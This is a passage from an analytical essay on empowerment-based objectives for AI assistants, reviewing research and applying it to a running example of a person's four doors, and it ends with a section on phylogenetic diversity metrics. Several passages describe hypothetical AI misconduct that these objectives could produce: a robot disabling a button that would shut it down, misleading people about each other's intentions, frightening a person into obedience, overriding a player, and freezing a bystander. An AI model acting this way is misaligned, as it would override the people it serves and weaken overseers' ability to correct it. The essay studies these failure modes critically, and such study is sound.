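An AI that tries to keep people's choices open has a reason to leave Ana's four doors unlocked even when it knows which one she will take. Empowerment measures such choices in bits. Researchers first used it to give robots without a task something to aim for, and later proposed that robots should try to raise the empowerment of the people around them. These two objectives treat predictable people differently.

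### A channel from actions to places

The capacity of a telephone line is the most information it could carry, however much or little people say on it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, applied this idea to living things and robots. They treat the world as a channel that carries information from what an agent does to what it later senses, and they define empowerment as the channel's capacity:

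E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)].

Here s is the current situation, A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is what it senses afterwards. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. The first entropy is high when many different things could happen, and subtracting the second removes any variety that the agent doesn't control. A door that opened onto a different random street each morning would therefore add nothing to empowerment.

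If the four doors open onto four different streets, Ana, Ben and Cleo each score log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Ana's habit costs her nothing, because the maximum covers what she could do and not what she does. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Had they used Ana's actual choices, she would score 0.24 bits, although she is as free as Ben to use any door. (In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues do use people's actual choices, and call the result effective empowerment.)

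Locking a door lowers the score. With three doors open, each person scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. They score the same if all four doors open but two lead to the same street. With only one door open, everyone scores zero, including Ana, though she might not notice the change for weeks.

Klyubin and colleagues think empowerment captures something many goods have in common. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move and reproduce, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. An agent can also value an option without using it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff but does not prefer to jump.

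### An AI that maximises its own empowerment

Suppose an AI can ask Ana either to take an umbrella or to leave it at home, and she always does as it asks. The AI can then bring about either outcome, so she gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If she does the opposite with probability *e*, the empowerment is 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability. Errors on 11% of mornings reduce it to 0.5 bits. If she takes the umbrella every day whatever the AI asks, she gives it no empowerment, although she is perfectly predictable. Someone who always did the opposite would give it a full bit, because the AI could ask for the reverse of what it wanted.

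Better models raise these scores. Suppose the AI knows that Ben either always complies or always does the opposite, but thinks the two equally likely. To the AI, both requests then seem equally likely to produce an umbrella, so it computes 0 bits. Once it learns which kind of person Ben is, it computes 1 bit. Salge and Polani explain that an agent's estimate of its empowerment falls in the same way whether its uncertainty comes from real randomness or from a poor model. For this objective, the reverse of the argument's second premise holds, since people supply more empowerment as the system learns to predict their responses.

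Unpredictable people can also reduce an AI's control over other things. Salge and Polani simulated a robot with a safety device that switched it off whenever a person came too close. When the robot had a more accurate model of where the person was heading, it could stay nearby, behind them, and keep more of its empowerment. They also describe a computer-game companion that avoided standing where the player could shoot it, because it treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely. It was less likely to flee once its designers had it assume that the player would not kill it.

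None of this gives the AI a reason to care what happens to Ana. A light switch that works every time also provides 1 bit. If Ana makes errors on 11% of mornings, the AI could gain half a bit by training her out of them or by frightening her into obedience. If she provides nothing the AI can use, it has no reason to stay near her. Salge and Polani say that a robot driven only by its own empowerment is likely to drift away from such people.

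An AI of this kind might not seek out everyone who would respond to it. In simulations by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, agents that maximised their own empowerment tended to stay at one of the two food sources, where they had more control.

An AI can also gain control by taking it from people. Salge and Polani describe control over a shared part of the world as a limited resource, because if one agent has full control of it, the other has none. If an AI could choose which of the four doors to unlock each morning, it would gain 2 bits of empowerment and Ana would lose hers.

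### Raising the person's empowerment instead

Salge and Polani therefore give the robot two more things to maximise. Human empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the person's own senses. Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's senses. Maximising it rewards the robot for staying where the person can influence it and for responding to them consistently. Together, the three measures are meant to work roughly like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves.

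In one simulation, a laser barrier blocked a person's way but was harmless to the robot. The robot raised the person's empowerment most by standing in the beam so that the person could walk past. It had an incentive to do this only when the person was close enough to use the gap. Standing right beside the person lowered their empowerment, because the robot was then in their way.

What the robot protects depends on how far ahead it looks and what it assumes the person can sense. Salge and Polani point out that people accept some limits on their freedom now, such as environmental laws, to prevent greater losses later. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead would miss those later losses. If the robot assumes that Ana can sense only her own location, it will protect her movement but not her ability to send a letter or change the music.

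Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested an assistant of this kind with people. Their opening illustration has four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place. A robot that guesses where the person wants to go may open the wrong door. A robot that raises her empowerment opens one door to each place she can reach, since opening the others wouldn't let her reach anywhere new.

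Du and colleagues add c × the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward, for instance for avoiding collisions, where c sets how much empowerment counts. They compared this method with guessing the person's goal. In the test, a simulated person stood in the centre of a small grid with heavy blocks on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal.

| How the assistant decided | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
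|---|---|---|
| Guessed between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guessed between two goals, neither right | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guessed among all spaces in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raised the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistant failed when it put a block on top of the goal. The person then stood waiting beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. The empowering assistant avoided this because a trapped person has few options wherever they want to go. It was slower because it cleared paths the person didn't need.

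The test with people used *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a randomly placed landing site. Twenty participants each played 50 rounds with an ordinary computer copilot and 50 with one that also earned an empowerment bonus. Neither copilot could see the site. Computing real empowerment took too long, so the researchers instead simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the spacecraft's final positions were spread. Participants landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that earned the bonus. They also said the second copilot made parts of the task easier, but their sense of control was not reliably higher.

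When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because the spacecraft could still go almost anywhere until it landed. The same objective could make an assistant obstruct any decision that is hard to undo, such as selling a house or having a child.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

A person with many options may still be unable to get what they want, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, redefine power to deal with this. For each goal g that a person might have, they ask how likely she would be to attain it if she pursued it. Call this chance C(g), reduced slightly for each step of delay. Her power, in bits, is

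I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

with the sum taken over all the possible goals. If she can be sure of attaining whichever of *k* goals she chooses, her power is log₂ *k*. Counting only the four streets as goals, and ignoring the delay, Ana, Ben and Cleo have 2 bits each, as before.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. At that value, if each of Ana's four doors jams half the time, her power is log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits. Two doors that always open would give her 1 bit.

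Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't try to find out which goal a person has. The piano-moving robot of the off-switch game stops consulting Ana once it is sure what she wants, but this one would keep her options open however predictable she became. It also asks for confirmation, but it does so because she might have given the order by mistake. In one of their examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot does best to ask for one confirmation and then obey. But if people had more power with the robot's help, it would usually disable a button that destroyed it. It might also mislead people about each other's intentions if that helped them attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham derive these results from simple models and informal reasoning, and have not yet tested the objective with people.

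The robot also needs a model of what each person would do to pursue each goal, and errors in that model could be serious for people with habits. Watching Ana use her door shows only what she does when she wants to go to her usual street, not what she would do if she wanted to go elsewhere. A system that assumed she would use the same door 97% of the time whatever her goal would calculate her power as log₂(0.97² + 3 × 0.01²), or about −0.09 bits. Locking the other three doors would then appear to raise her power to zero, because she could no longer take one of them by accident. If the system made the same mistake about Ben, he would appear to gain 2 bits by losing three doors.

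Shortening the list of options is sometimes right. Suppose Ana has a panel of buttons and is five times as likely to press the one she wants as any other given button. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives four as the best number of buttons. She then presses the right one five times in eight, and her power is 0.64 bits. With forty buttons, her power would fall to −0.95 bits, although Klyubin and colleagues' measure would rise to 5.3 bits because it assumes that people use their options perfectly. But the robot has to know that Ana is making mistakes rather than choosing the same thing each time.

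### Weighing one person's options against another's

An assistant that serves one person can harm others. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, cite a study in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the simulated environments. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power into a single score,

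P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I),

where the sum covers all people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the robot objects to inequality. Each person's term shrinks as their power grows, so the robot gains most by helping those who have least. With ξ = 1, raising someone from 0 bits to 1 reduces the sum by 0.5, but raising someone from 3 bits to 4 reduces it by only 0.06. A low score under a curiosity objective leads to neglect. Here it earns a person more of the robot's help, provided that help would increase their power.

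If Ana, Ben and Cleo have 2 bits each and ξ = 1, the sum is 0.75. If someone locks three of Ana's doors, her term becomes 1, so even unlimited power for Ben and Cleo could not bring the sum back down to 0.75. In larger groups, this protection requires a higher ξ. Heitzig and Potham prove that as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to *k* people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking one person from 1 bit to zero. With ξ = 1, that protects someone against the interests of only one other person. To protect them against eight billion, ξ would have to be about 33. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a way to guarantee everyone some minimal rights.

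### Options that nobody wants

Myers and colleagues object that Du and colleagues' method doesn't necessarily help people reach their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a stronger result about empowerment itself, using an example in which a robot must choose between two arrangements for a person with four goals. Under the first, the person can reach any of the goals within three steps. That allows 13 courses of events (four goals, each reached at one of three steps, or none reached), which is 3.7 bits. Under the second, the person can't reach the goals but has a board of seven switches and can flip one or none at each step. Eight choices at each of three steps come to 9 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, and more switches would strengthen its preference.

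The robot could lock all four doors and give Ana a large panel of lights. The problem could return under Heitzig and Potham's formula if the robot counted every pattern of lights as a goal Ana might have, because the panel would then give her a great deal of power by that measure too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of goals in this way.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether an option does what a person expects. If someone secretly swapped the streets behind Ana's doors, her four choices would still lead to four different places, so her empowerment would still be 2 bits. But she would go to the wrong street every morning until she learned the new arrangement. Heitzig and Potham's measure would reflect this if the robot's model of Ana included her mistaken belief.

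Looking further ahead, to the places each door leads to, partly corrects a simple count of doors. If Ana's usual door leads to a station with 16 destinations and the other three lead to dead ends, she can reach 19 places, which gives an empowerment of 4.25 bits. Locking the station door would reduce this by 2.7 bits, and locking any other door would reduce it by 0.08. But if her usual door leads only to her mother's house and one she hardly uses leads to the station, the count would wrongly favor the station door over the one she uses.

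The obvious remedy is to give more weight to goals that people are likely to have, by replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by the robot's current beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest this as a compromise between their robot and one that learns what a person wants. If the robot estimated those weights from the doors people use, locking doors would reduce each person's measured power as follows.

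| Doors locked | All goals equal: anyone's loss | Weighted by likely goals: Ana's loss | Weighted by likely goals: Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's usual door | 0.42 bits | 5.06 bits | 0.42 bits |
| One other door | 0.42 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.42 bits |
| All three other doors | 2 bits | 0.04 bits | 2 bits |

Unlike a plain count, the weights protect the door that matters most to Ana. But they also bring back a penalty for being predictable, because the robot could now take away three quarters of her choices with almost no loss in its score, while doing the same to Ben would lower the score by 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham propose to control this penalty by adjusting how fast the robot learns and unlearns people's goals. If the robot gave half its weight to what it had learned about Ana and spread the other half equally over the four streets, locking her three rarely used doors would lower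 the score by 0.7 bits, and locking her usual one would lower it by 1.4.

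## Empowerment measured from what a person actually does

Heitzig and Potham treat weighting goals by how often a person seems to pursue them as an optional compromise. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a version of empowerment, called effective empowerment, that has a similar weighting built in. This version is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, calculated for the way the person actually behaves.

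Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, illustrate the difference between empowerment and effective empowerment with the example of a hiker on a mountain peak. If many trails lead down, she has high empowerment even if she never takes any of them. Her effective empowerment is high only if she takes different trails on different occasions.

### Why Myers and colleagues dropped the maximum

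Myers and colleagues used people's actual behaviour mainly because an assistant can watch it, whereas finding the maximum would take data on all the other ways a person might have acted. They also wanted to help people reach the places they want to go, which counting every possible option doesn't ensure. They hoped that using actual behaviour would favour useful options without the assistant having to work out anyone's goals.

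Their score is the average, over how the person and the assistant behave, of

E = Σ γᵗ · I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ),

where Aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the situation at the time, S⁺ is a situation some random number of steps later, and γ is the discount. To estimate it, they train two forecasters of what will happen later, only one of which sees the person's action. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the first forecaster's probability for what did happen, minus the logarithm of the second's. It therefore earns more when the person's choice makes a difference to the forecast.

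If each of Ana's doors opens onto a different street, the first forecaster can predict from her action which street she will be in. On a usual morning, the second already gives that street a probability of 97%. The reward is therefore −log₂ 0.97, the same reward that an agent rewarded for prediction error gets from watching her. The two rewards differ only when something other than the person's choice causes the surprise, as when a door opens onto a random street.

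Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players share a kitchen. Its partner was a program trained to imitate human players, so no real people took part. In a cramped kitchen, the pair averaged 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' older method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where all scores were low, the new method scored 8.4 and the random assistant 6.0. In one example with two pots, one of them nearly full, the assistant waited until its partner put an onion in the emptier pot, then added another onion to that pot.

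Computing the maximum has since become more practical. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by having an agent learn as many distinct skills as it can from each position, then seek out the positions that allow the most skills. In Crafter, a game of survival and building, the agents learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear. But those agents were measuring their own empowerment and could practise as much as they needed, whereas an assistant estimating Ana's empowerment can't make her spend months trying out everything she could do.

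### A score that can't exceed a person's entropy

Dropping the maximum has a consequence for people with regular habits. Mutual information can be written as

I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s) ≤ H(A | s).

The second entropy is the uncertainty about what the person did that remains once the outcome is known. It is never negative, so the score for a single choice can't exceed the entropy of that choice. Ana's limit is 0.24 bits and Ben's is 2 bits. If each door leads to a different street, the outcome reveals which door they took, and both reach their limits. Someone who always takes the same door scores zero, however many doors are open.

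This follows from the definition alone. Myers and colleagues don't present the score as a judgement of anyone's worth, and they treat whom to empower as a separate question that designers must answer carefully. Belikov describes a score of this kind as a lower bound on empowerment. On that reading, Ana's score of 0.24 bits is a poor estimate of the 2 bits of influence she could have.

If people choose only among open doors, an assistant that maximised the lower figure would lower Ana's score by only 0.24 bits if it locked her three rarely used doors, while doing the same to Ben would lower his by 2 bits. Locking the door Ana almost always uses could even raise her score, by making her harder to predict without giving her anything she wanted. If she then spread her mornings evenly over the other three, as her past exceptions suggest, she would score log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

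Cleo's score depends on what the assistant counts as part of the situation. Myers and colleagues' proofs include everything the person has done so far. The assistant can then work out Cleo's current order, and her score averages about 0.3 bits, close to Ana's. If the situation included only the day's weather, she would score 2 bits, like Ben.

For the same reason, Ana's score can depend on whether the assistant knows who she is. Suppose everyone in a town is as regular as Ana, but a quarter of the residents favour each door. An assistant that learned from all of them without telling them apart would treat any resident as equally likely to take each door, which gives a score of 2 bits. It would have good reason to keep all the doors open. Once it could recognise Ana and remember her habits, her score would fall to 0.24 bits. The argument's second premise holds in this case, because knowing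 her better lowers her score even though she hasn't changed.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between their score and how well people do. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where J is the reward the person gets on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, β measures how reliably she picks the action that is best for her, and e is about 2.72. A high score therefore guarantees her some reward. A low score is compatible with any reward at all, so Ana could get exactly what she wants every morning and still score almost nothing. The guarantee also weakens as β rises, which means it offers least to people who choose most consistently.

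The proof assumes that a person is equally likely to want any outcome. Myers and colleagues note that without this assumption, the score would need a correction to favour the outcomes people are more likely to want. *The Geometry of Empowerment* shows that when an agent is more likely to want some outcomes than others, a position with high ordinary empowerment may give it no advantage in the tasks it actually faces.

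### An assistant that writes what it can predict

Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a large block of suggested code and then have to fix the part based on a wrong guess. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used effective empowerment to teach an assistant when to stop. They reason that when someone writes predictable text, their choice of words has little influence on what follows, so the assistant should write that text and hand control back when the next step is uncertain.

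Their training method, called Empower, works on finished programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Have a language model read the part before the cut and give a probability to each piece of text that actually came next.
3. Add up the surprise, −log₂ of each probability, and keep the longest stretch whose total stays below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

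Total surprise is below η when the probability of the whole stretch is above 2^(−η). In their simulated tests, η was 0.32, so the stretch had to be at least about 80% likely. Suppose the model gives the next four pieces probabilities of 95%, 95%, 95% and 30%. The first three together have a probability of 86%, but adding the fourth reduces this to 26%, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

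The method estimates an upper limit on effective empowerment rather than calculating it. By the inequality above, a choice can't have more influence than it has entropy, and the method uses the surprise of the actual text as a rough estimate of that entropy. This is a safe way to identify where people have little influence, but it is poor at identifying where they have a lot. For example, the name a programmer gives a variable may be hard to predict but make no difference to the program, and the assistant would stop there too.

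Ellis and colleagues trained three small assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. A larger language model, Gemma, wrote the solutions in place of human programmers. They then tested the assistants on 554 new problems, with a model again playing the programmer. At each turn, the model accepted or rejected an assistant's suggestion and added a little code of its own.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Problems solved with Empower | With the best alternative |
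|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, though one of the gains is small. The alternatives included untrained assistants and assistants trained to stop after a fixed or random number of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The abstract reports an average improvement of 192%, which is close to the largest gain over a single alternative, from 9.7% to 28.2% success.

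As the programmer, Llama accepted more suggestions from the untrained assistants limited to ten tokens than from Empower, but solved fewer problems with their help. Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that counts only correct programs and deducts points for all the text the programmer had to read or write. Empower also had the highest score on this measure.

Eighteen people then tried the assistant. Each worked alone for 25 minutes on one of two Python exercises, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One exercise was to simulate a player walking on a grid with patches of lava. One assistant used Empower with a looser threshold of 4 bits. The other was the same model without the training, limited to twenty tokens at a time. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

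| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% of participants | 22% |
| Suggestions shown to each person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants thus saw 38% fewer suggestions from Empower and accepted them at a 31% higher rate. In total, they accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained assistant. More participants found Empower's suggestions relevant (61%), but with 18 people that could easily be chance.

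Participants may have preferred Empower mainly because it interrupted them less, rather than because it empowered them. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that programmers accept about 30% of the suggestions JetBrains's tools show them, and estimates that the company could drop two thirds of its completions without making the tools much worse to use. Empower made fewer and shorter suggestions than its rival, so the study with people can't separate the two explanations. In the simulated tests, however, Empower also beat assistants trained to stop after ten or twenty tokens, which suggests that where it stopped mattered as well as how soon.

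### What a better predictor would take over

The amount of text the assistant writes depends on the model that judges what is predictable. On average, a person's surprise to that model is

average surprise = the person's entropy + the extra surprise caused by the model's errors.

*From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) makes the same division for code, between noise in the data and the limits of what a model knows. A better model removes only the second part. The total surprise then grows more slowly, so the assistant can write more before reaching the threshold, about twice as much if the surprise of each piece of text halves.

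Suppose an assistant with the 0.32-bit threshold can open doors for people in advance. Before it knows anyone's habits, it gives every door a probability of 25%. Each choice then counts as 2 bits, so the assistant leaves them all to Ana and Ben. After a year of watching, one of Ana's usual mornings counts as only 0.04 bits, so the assistant would take over seven in a row. Each of Ben's still counts as 2 bits, so he would go on choosing for himself. Cleo would keep her choices until the assistant worked out her order, and then lose most of them.

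Ellis and colleagues limited their predictor by showing it only the code written so far, not the exercise the programmer was solving. In the example above, a model that had read the exercise might have given the fourth piece a probability of 97%, and the assistant would have kept writing. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measured how predictable 2,254 files of code were to various language models, and confirmed that predictability depends on the model. Ellis and colleagues used a model with 8 or 14 billion parameters, which is far weaker than today's best.

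An assistant that predicts poorly can also write too much for the person if it is overconfident. *From Guessing to Placeholding* reports that code models often invent wrong details with high certainty. It proposes that the model leave a marked gap where it is uncertain and continue writing after it. An assistant that combined this method with Empower could write the predictable text on both sides of a decision and leave the person only the gap to fill.

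### Whether taking over routine work helps people

An obvious reply is that people want this from an assistant. Few programmers enjoy typing the same opening lines repeatedly, and the assistant learns to write only what they would probably have written anyway, which leaves them more time for the decisions that matter. Empower also handed control back sooner than the alternative in the study. So Ana gets more help when her score is low, rather than being neglected.

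The reply is convincing for code, because a programmer mostly wants the finished program. It is weaker for things people want to do themselves. If Ana calls her mother every Sunday and they have much the same conversation each time, a good model could predict most of what she says. An assistant that made the call for her would save her an hour, but she wants to spend that hour talking to her mother. The method doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it measures only how predictable an action is.

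People can also learn by doing routine work. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites research on novice programmers who slowly accepted one suggestion after another, or followed suggestions that didn't match what they intended and then kept fixing errors without making progress. A beginner's next line is often easy to predict because it comes from a standard exercise, but a beginner who never writes that line may not learn how to write it.

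How the assistant takes over also matters. A programmer can ignore a suggestion, and participants in the study ignored more than nine in ten. Ellis and colleagues propose that future assistants could infer when someone would predictably take an action and take it for them automatically. If an assistant sent Ana through her usual door every morning, it would match her choice on 97 mornings in 100 and override it on the other three. Those three mornings account for 0.20 of her 0.24 bits, so by the standard of effective empowerment the assistant would have removed nearly all her influence.

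This suggests that taking over predictable work helps people only when they want the result more than the activity and can easily say no. A designer would have to check both conditions, because a model's confidence about what someone will do next isn't evidence of either.

### Influence, revealed goals and goals attained

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how effective empowerment relates to the other measures of a person's power. They imagine an observer who doesn't know which of N goals a person has and watches what happens for a fixed time. Goal revelation is how many bits the observer learns about the goal. They prove that

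floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

Realised influence is effective empowerment measured over the whole course of events. It can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all the ways a person could act, including the way she actually does. Revelation can't exceed realised influence, because a person's goal affects events only through what she does.

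The floor comes from imagining that the observer guesses a person's goal from what she achieves. If people attain whichever goal they pursue with an average probability c, the guess is right at least that often. In the simplest case, with N equally likely goals that can't be attained together, revelation is therefore at least

log₂ N − h(1 − c) − (1 − c) · log₂(N − 1),

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. If the goals are the four streets and each door works 90% of the time, the floor is 1.37 bits. If the doors always work, it is 2 bits.

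**The observer's prior.** The two middle quantities depend on how likely the observer thinks each goal is before watching. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues usually make all the goals equally likely, to represent a designer who doesn't know what a particular person wants, but they also allow frequencies taken from records of past behavior. The choice makes the following difference for people who always walk straight to the street they want, through doors that always work.

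| | Empowerment | Revelation and realised influence, goals equally likely | The same, with odds from each person's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Ben | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Cleo | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits from door counts, 0 once the observer knows her order |

With equal odds, the formula is based on what Ana would do if she wanted to go to each street in turn, so her habits don't lower her score. With odds from her record, it measures how much today's choice adds to what the observer already expected. If the observer keeps updating those odds, her score will fall each time it learns more about her. The attainment-based measure of power doesn't use these odds, so it doesn't fall as the observer learns.

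Consistent people score low on the measure in the last column for a reason that has little to do with how much control they have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that someone who pursues a known goal optimally does not act randomly, and so has no measured influence. To maximise the measure, a person would have to randomise, which people who pursue a goal well tend to avoid.

An observer may also wrongly assume that a person who acts the same way each time has the same goal each time. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of visible behaviour, watching can reveal at most one bit about which goal a person has. Ana might use her usual door to visit a friend one day and a library the next. If the observer records only which door she uses, both trips look the same, and her life looks less varied than it is.

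Each quantity in the chain can be large while the one below it is zero. In the example of the useless switches, the board that gave a person more empowerment revealed nothing about her goals, while the arrangement that let her reach all four goals revealed 2 bits, the most possible. Measuring the influence she actually has works better here than measuring the most influence she could have. Switches she ignores add nothing to her effective empowerment, so an assistant that maximised it would choose the useful arrangement. If she flipped the switches at random, though, that would still count as influence.

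The second counterexample, which resembles the swapped streets behind Ana's doors, also defeats effective empowerment. Suppose a control panel delivers whichever of two goals a person chooses 90% of the time and visibly fails the rest of the time. Then someone swaps the wires. If she keeps pressing the same buttons, she never gets what she wants, but an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits about her goal from the result. An assistant that rewarded itself for her influence would therefore have no reason to fix the panel.

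Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared how the measures ranked 50 situations in each of 1,000 randomly generated environments without either of these traps. Empowerment and revelation ranked the same situation first 57.8% of the time, and revelation and the attainment floor did so 41.8% of the time. They don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective for an AI system. They suggest monitoring systems already in use by estimating from records how often people attain the goals they pursue, compared with chance. They advise against training on this estimate, because a system rewarded for its own measurement has an incentive to distort it.

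### Bystanders, and adding up two people's scores

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used the same measure in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* to study how an assistant affects people it isn't helping. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to serve only the user, then checked whether the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 400 generated layouts, 100 for each set of abilities.

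| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence when it maximised the user's empowerment | When it pursued the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates range from 27% to 96%, and the layouts were the same for both objectives, so the assistant's objective explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal froze the bystander to stop it getting in the way. The empowering assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated what the user could do, so it had less to gain from stopping the bystander. Sometimes the assistant harmed the bystander by neglecting it. In one layout, the bystander began boxed into a corner, and the assistant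 left it there because the user never had a reason to go there.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in another 110 layouts. The original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence in 106 of these. The summed reward increased it in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. As a result, the user reached fewer goals and the bystander reached more.

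Their study couldn't show whether summing people's empowerment treats regular and irregular people differently. They define empowerment by how people act, but their program estimated it by trying each possible action equally often and then moving everyone at random. That method gives Ana and Ben 2 bits each for four open doors. What follows is an inference about an assistant that used people's real habits, as the definition says.

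Suppose three of the four doors are stuck in both Ana's house and Ben's, and the assistant has time to repair only one house. Repairing Ana's doors would add 0.24 bits to the total and repairing Ben's would add 2, so the assistant would repair Ben's. It would do the same even if it could instead repair the houses of eight people like Ana, because that would add only 1.9 bits altogether. It would also choose Ben over any number of people who always used the same door, because repairing their doors would add zero bits.

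An assistant that maximizes the sum of people's scores could also take options from one person to give them to another. If it could give Ben a second working door only by blocking Ana's three spare ones, his score would rise by 1 bit and hers would fall by 0.24. Yang and colleagues note that it is hard to choose how much weight to give each person. Ana's score would need more than eight times the weight of Ben's for the assistant to be indifferent between repairing her doors and repairing his.

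Giving more weight to whoever has the least power wouldn't fix the problem. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power, where a lower sum is better, applying ξ = 1 to these scores means that repairing Ana's house would lower the sum by 0.15 and repairing Ben's would lower it by 0.75. Ben would still come first, because by this measure the assistant can do little for Ana. Once Ben's doors worked, Ana's score would remain the lowest even after her own house was repaired, so the assistant would have a strong reason to make her habits less regular.

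The size of the bias depends on how much of a person's life the score covers. Someone who takes the same door every day may be unpredictable in what she says, cooks or composes. If the score included all of these, Ana might score higher than Ben, who could be predictable once he is outside. An assistant that managed only doors would have no data on these other activities.

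## How conservation biology values distinct species

Conservation biologists must choose which endangered species to help first, much as an assistant with time to repair only one house must choose which one. Wicke and Mooers (2026), in *Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity*, trace the policy of prioritising species with few close relatives back to at least 1980, when the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) suggested favouring species that were the only members of their genus or family. In the early 1990s, several researchers turned the idea into formulas.

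### Branch length and shared features

An evolutionary tree shows how species descend from common ancestors. Each fork marks where a lineage split, and the length of a branch usually stands for time. In 1992 the biologist Daniel Faith defined the phylogenetic diversity (PD) of a set of species as the total length of the branches that connect them to the root of the tree.

In a hypothetical group of three frog species, the brown frog and the green frog split from each other 1 million years ago. The horned frog's lineage separated from theirs 10 million years ago, so the brown and green frogs share a branch that is 9 million years long. The PD of all three species is 1 + 1 + 9 + 10, or 21 million years. If the brown frog dies out, PD falls by only 1 million years, because the green frog still descends from the shared branch. If the brown and green frogs both die out, PD falls by 11 million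 years, and if only the horned frog dies out, it falls by 10 million.

Some conservationists value evolutionary history for its own sake, but Faith measured it mainly because it predicts species' features. *The Cladistic Basis for the Phylogenetic Diversity (PD) Measure* explains the assumption behind work on PD, that species share features because they inherited them from the same ancestors. Biologists routinely use shared features to reconstruct an evolutionary tree. Faith's measure reverses the inference and uses the tree to estimate how many features a set of species has.

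Suppose each lineage gains one new feature every million years and never loses any. The brown frog then has ten features that have appeared since the root of the tree, and the green frog shares nine of them. If the brown frog died out, a biologist could still learn about those nine by studying the green frog. Studying the brown and green frogs would reveal none of the horned frog's ten features. Under these assumptions, the PD lost with a species equals the number of its features that no surviving relative has, so a species adds little PD if its features can be predicted from its relatives.

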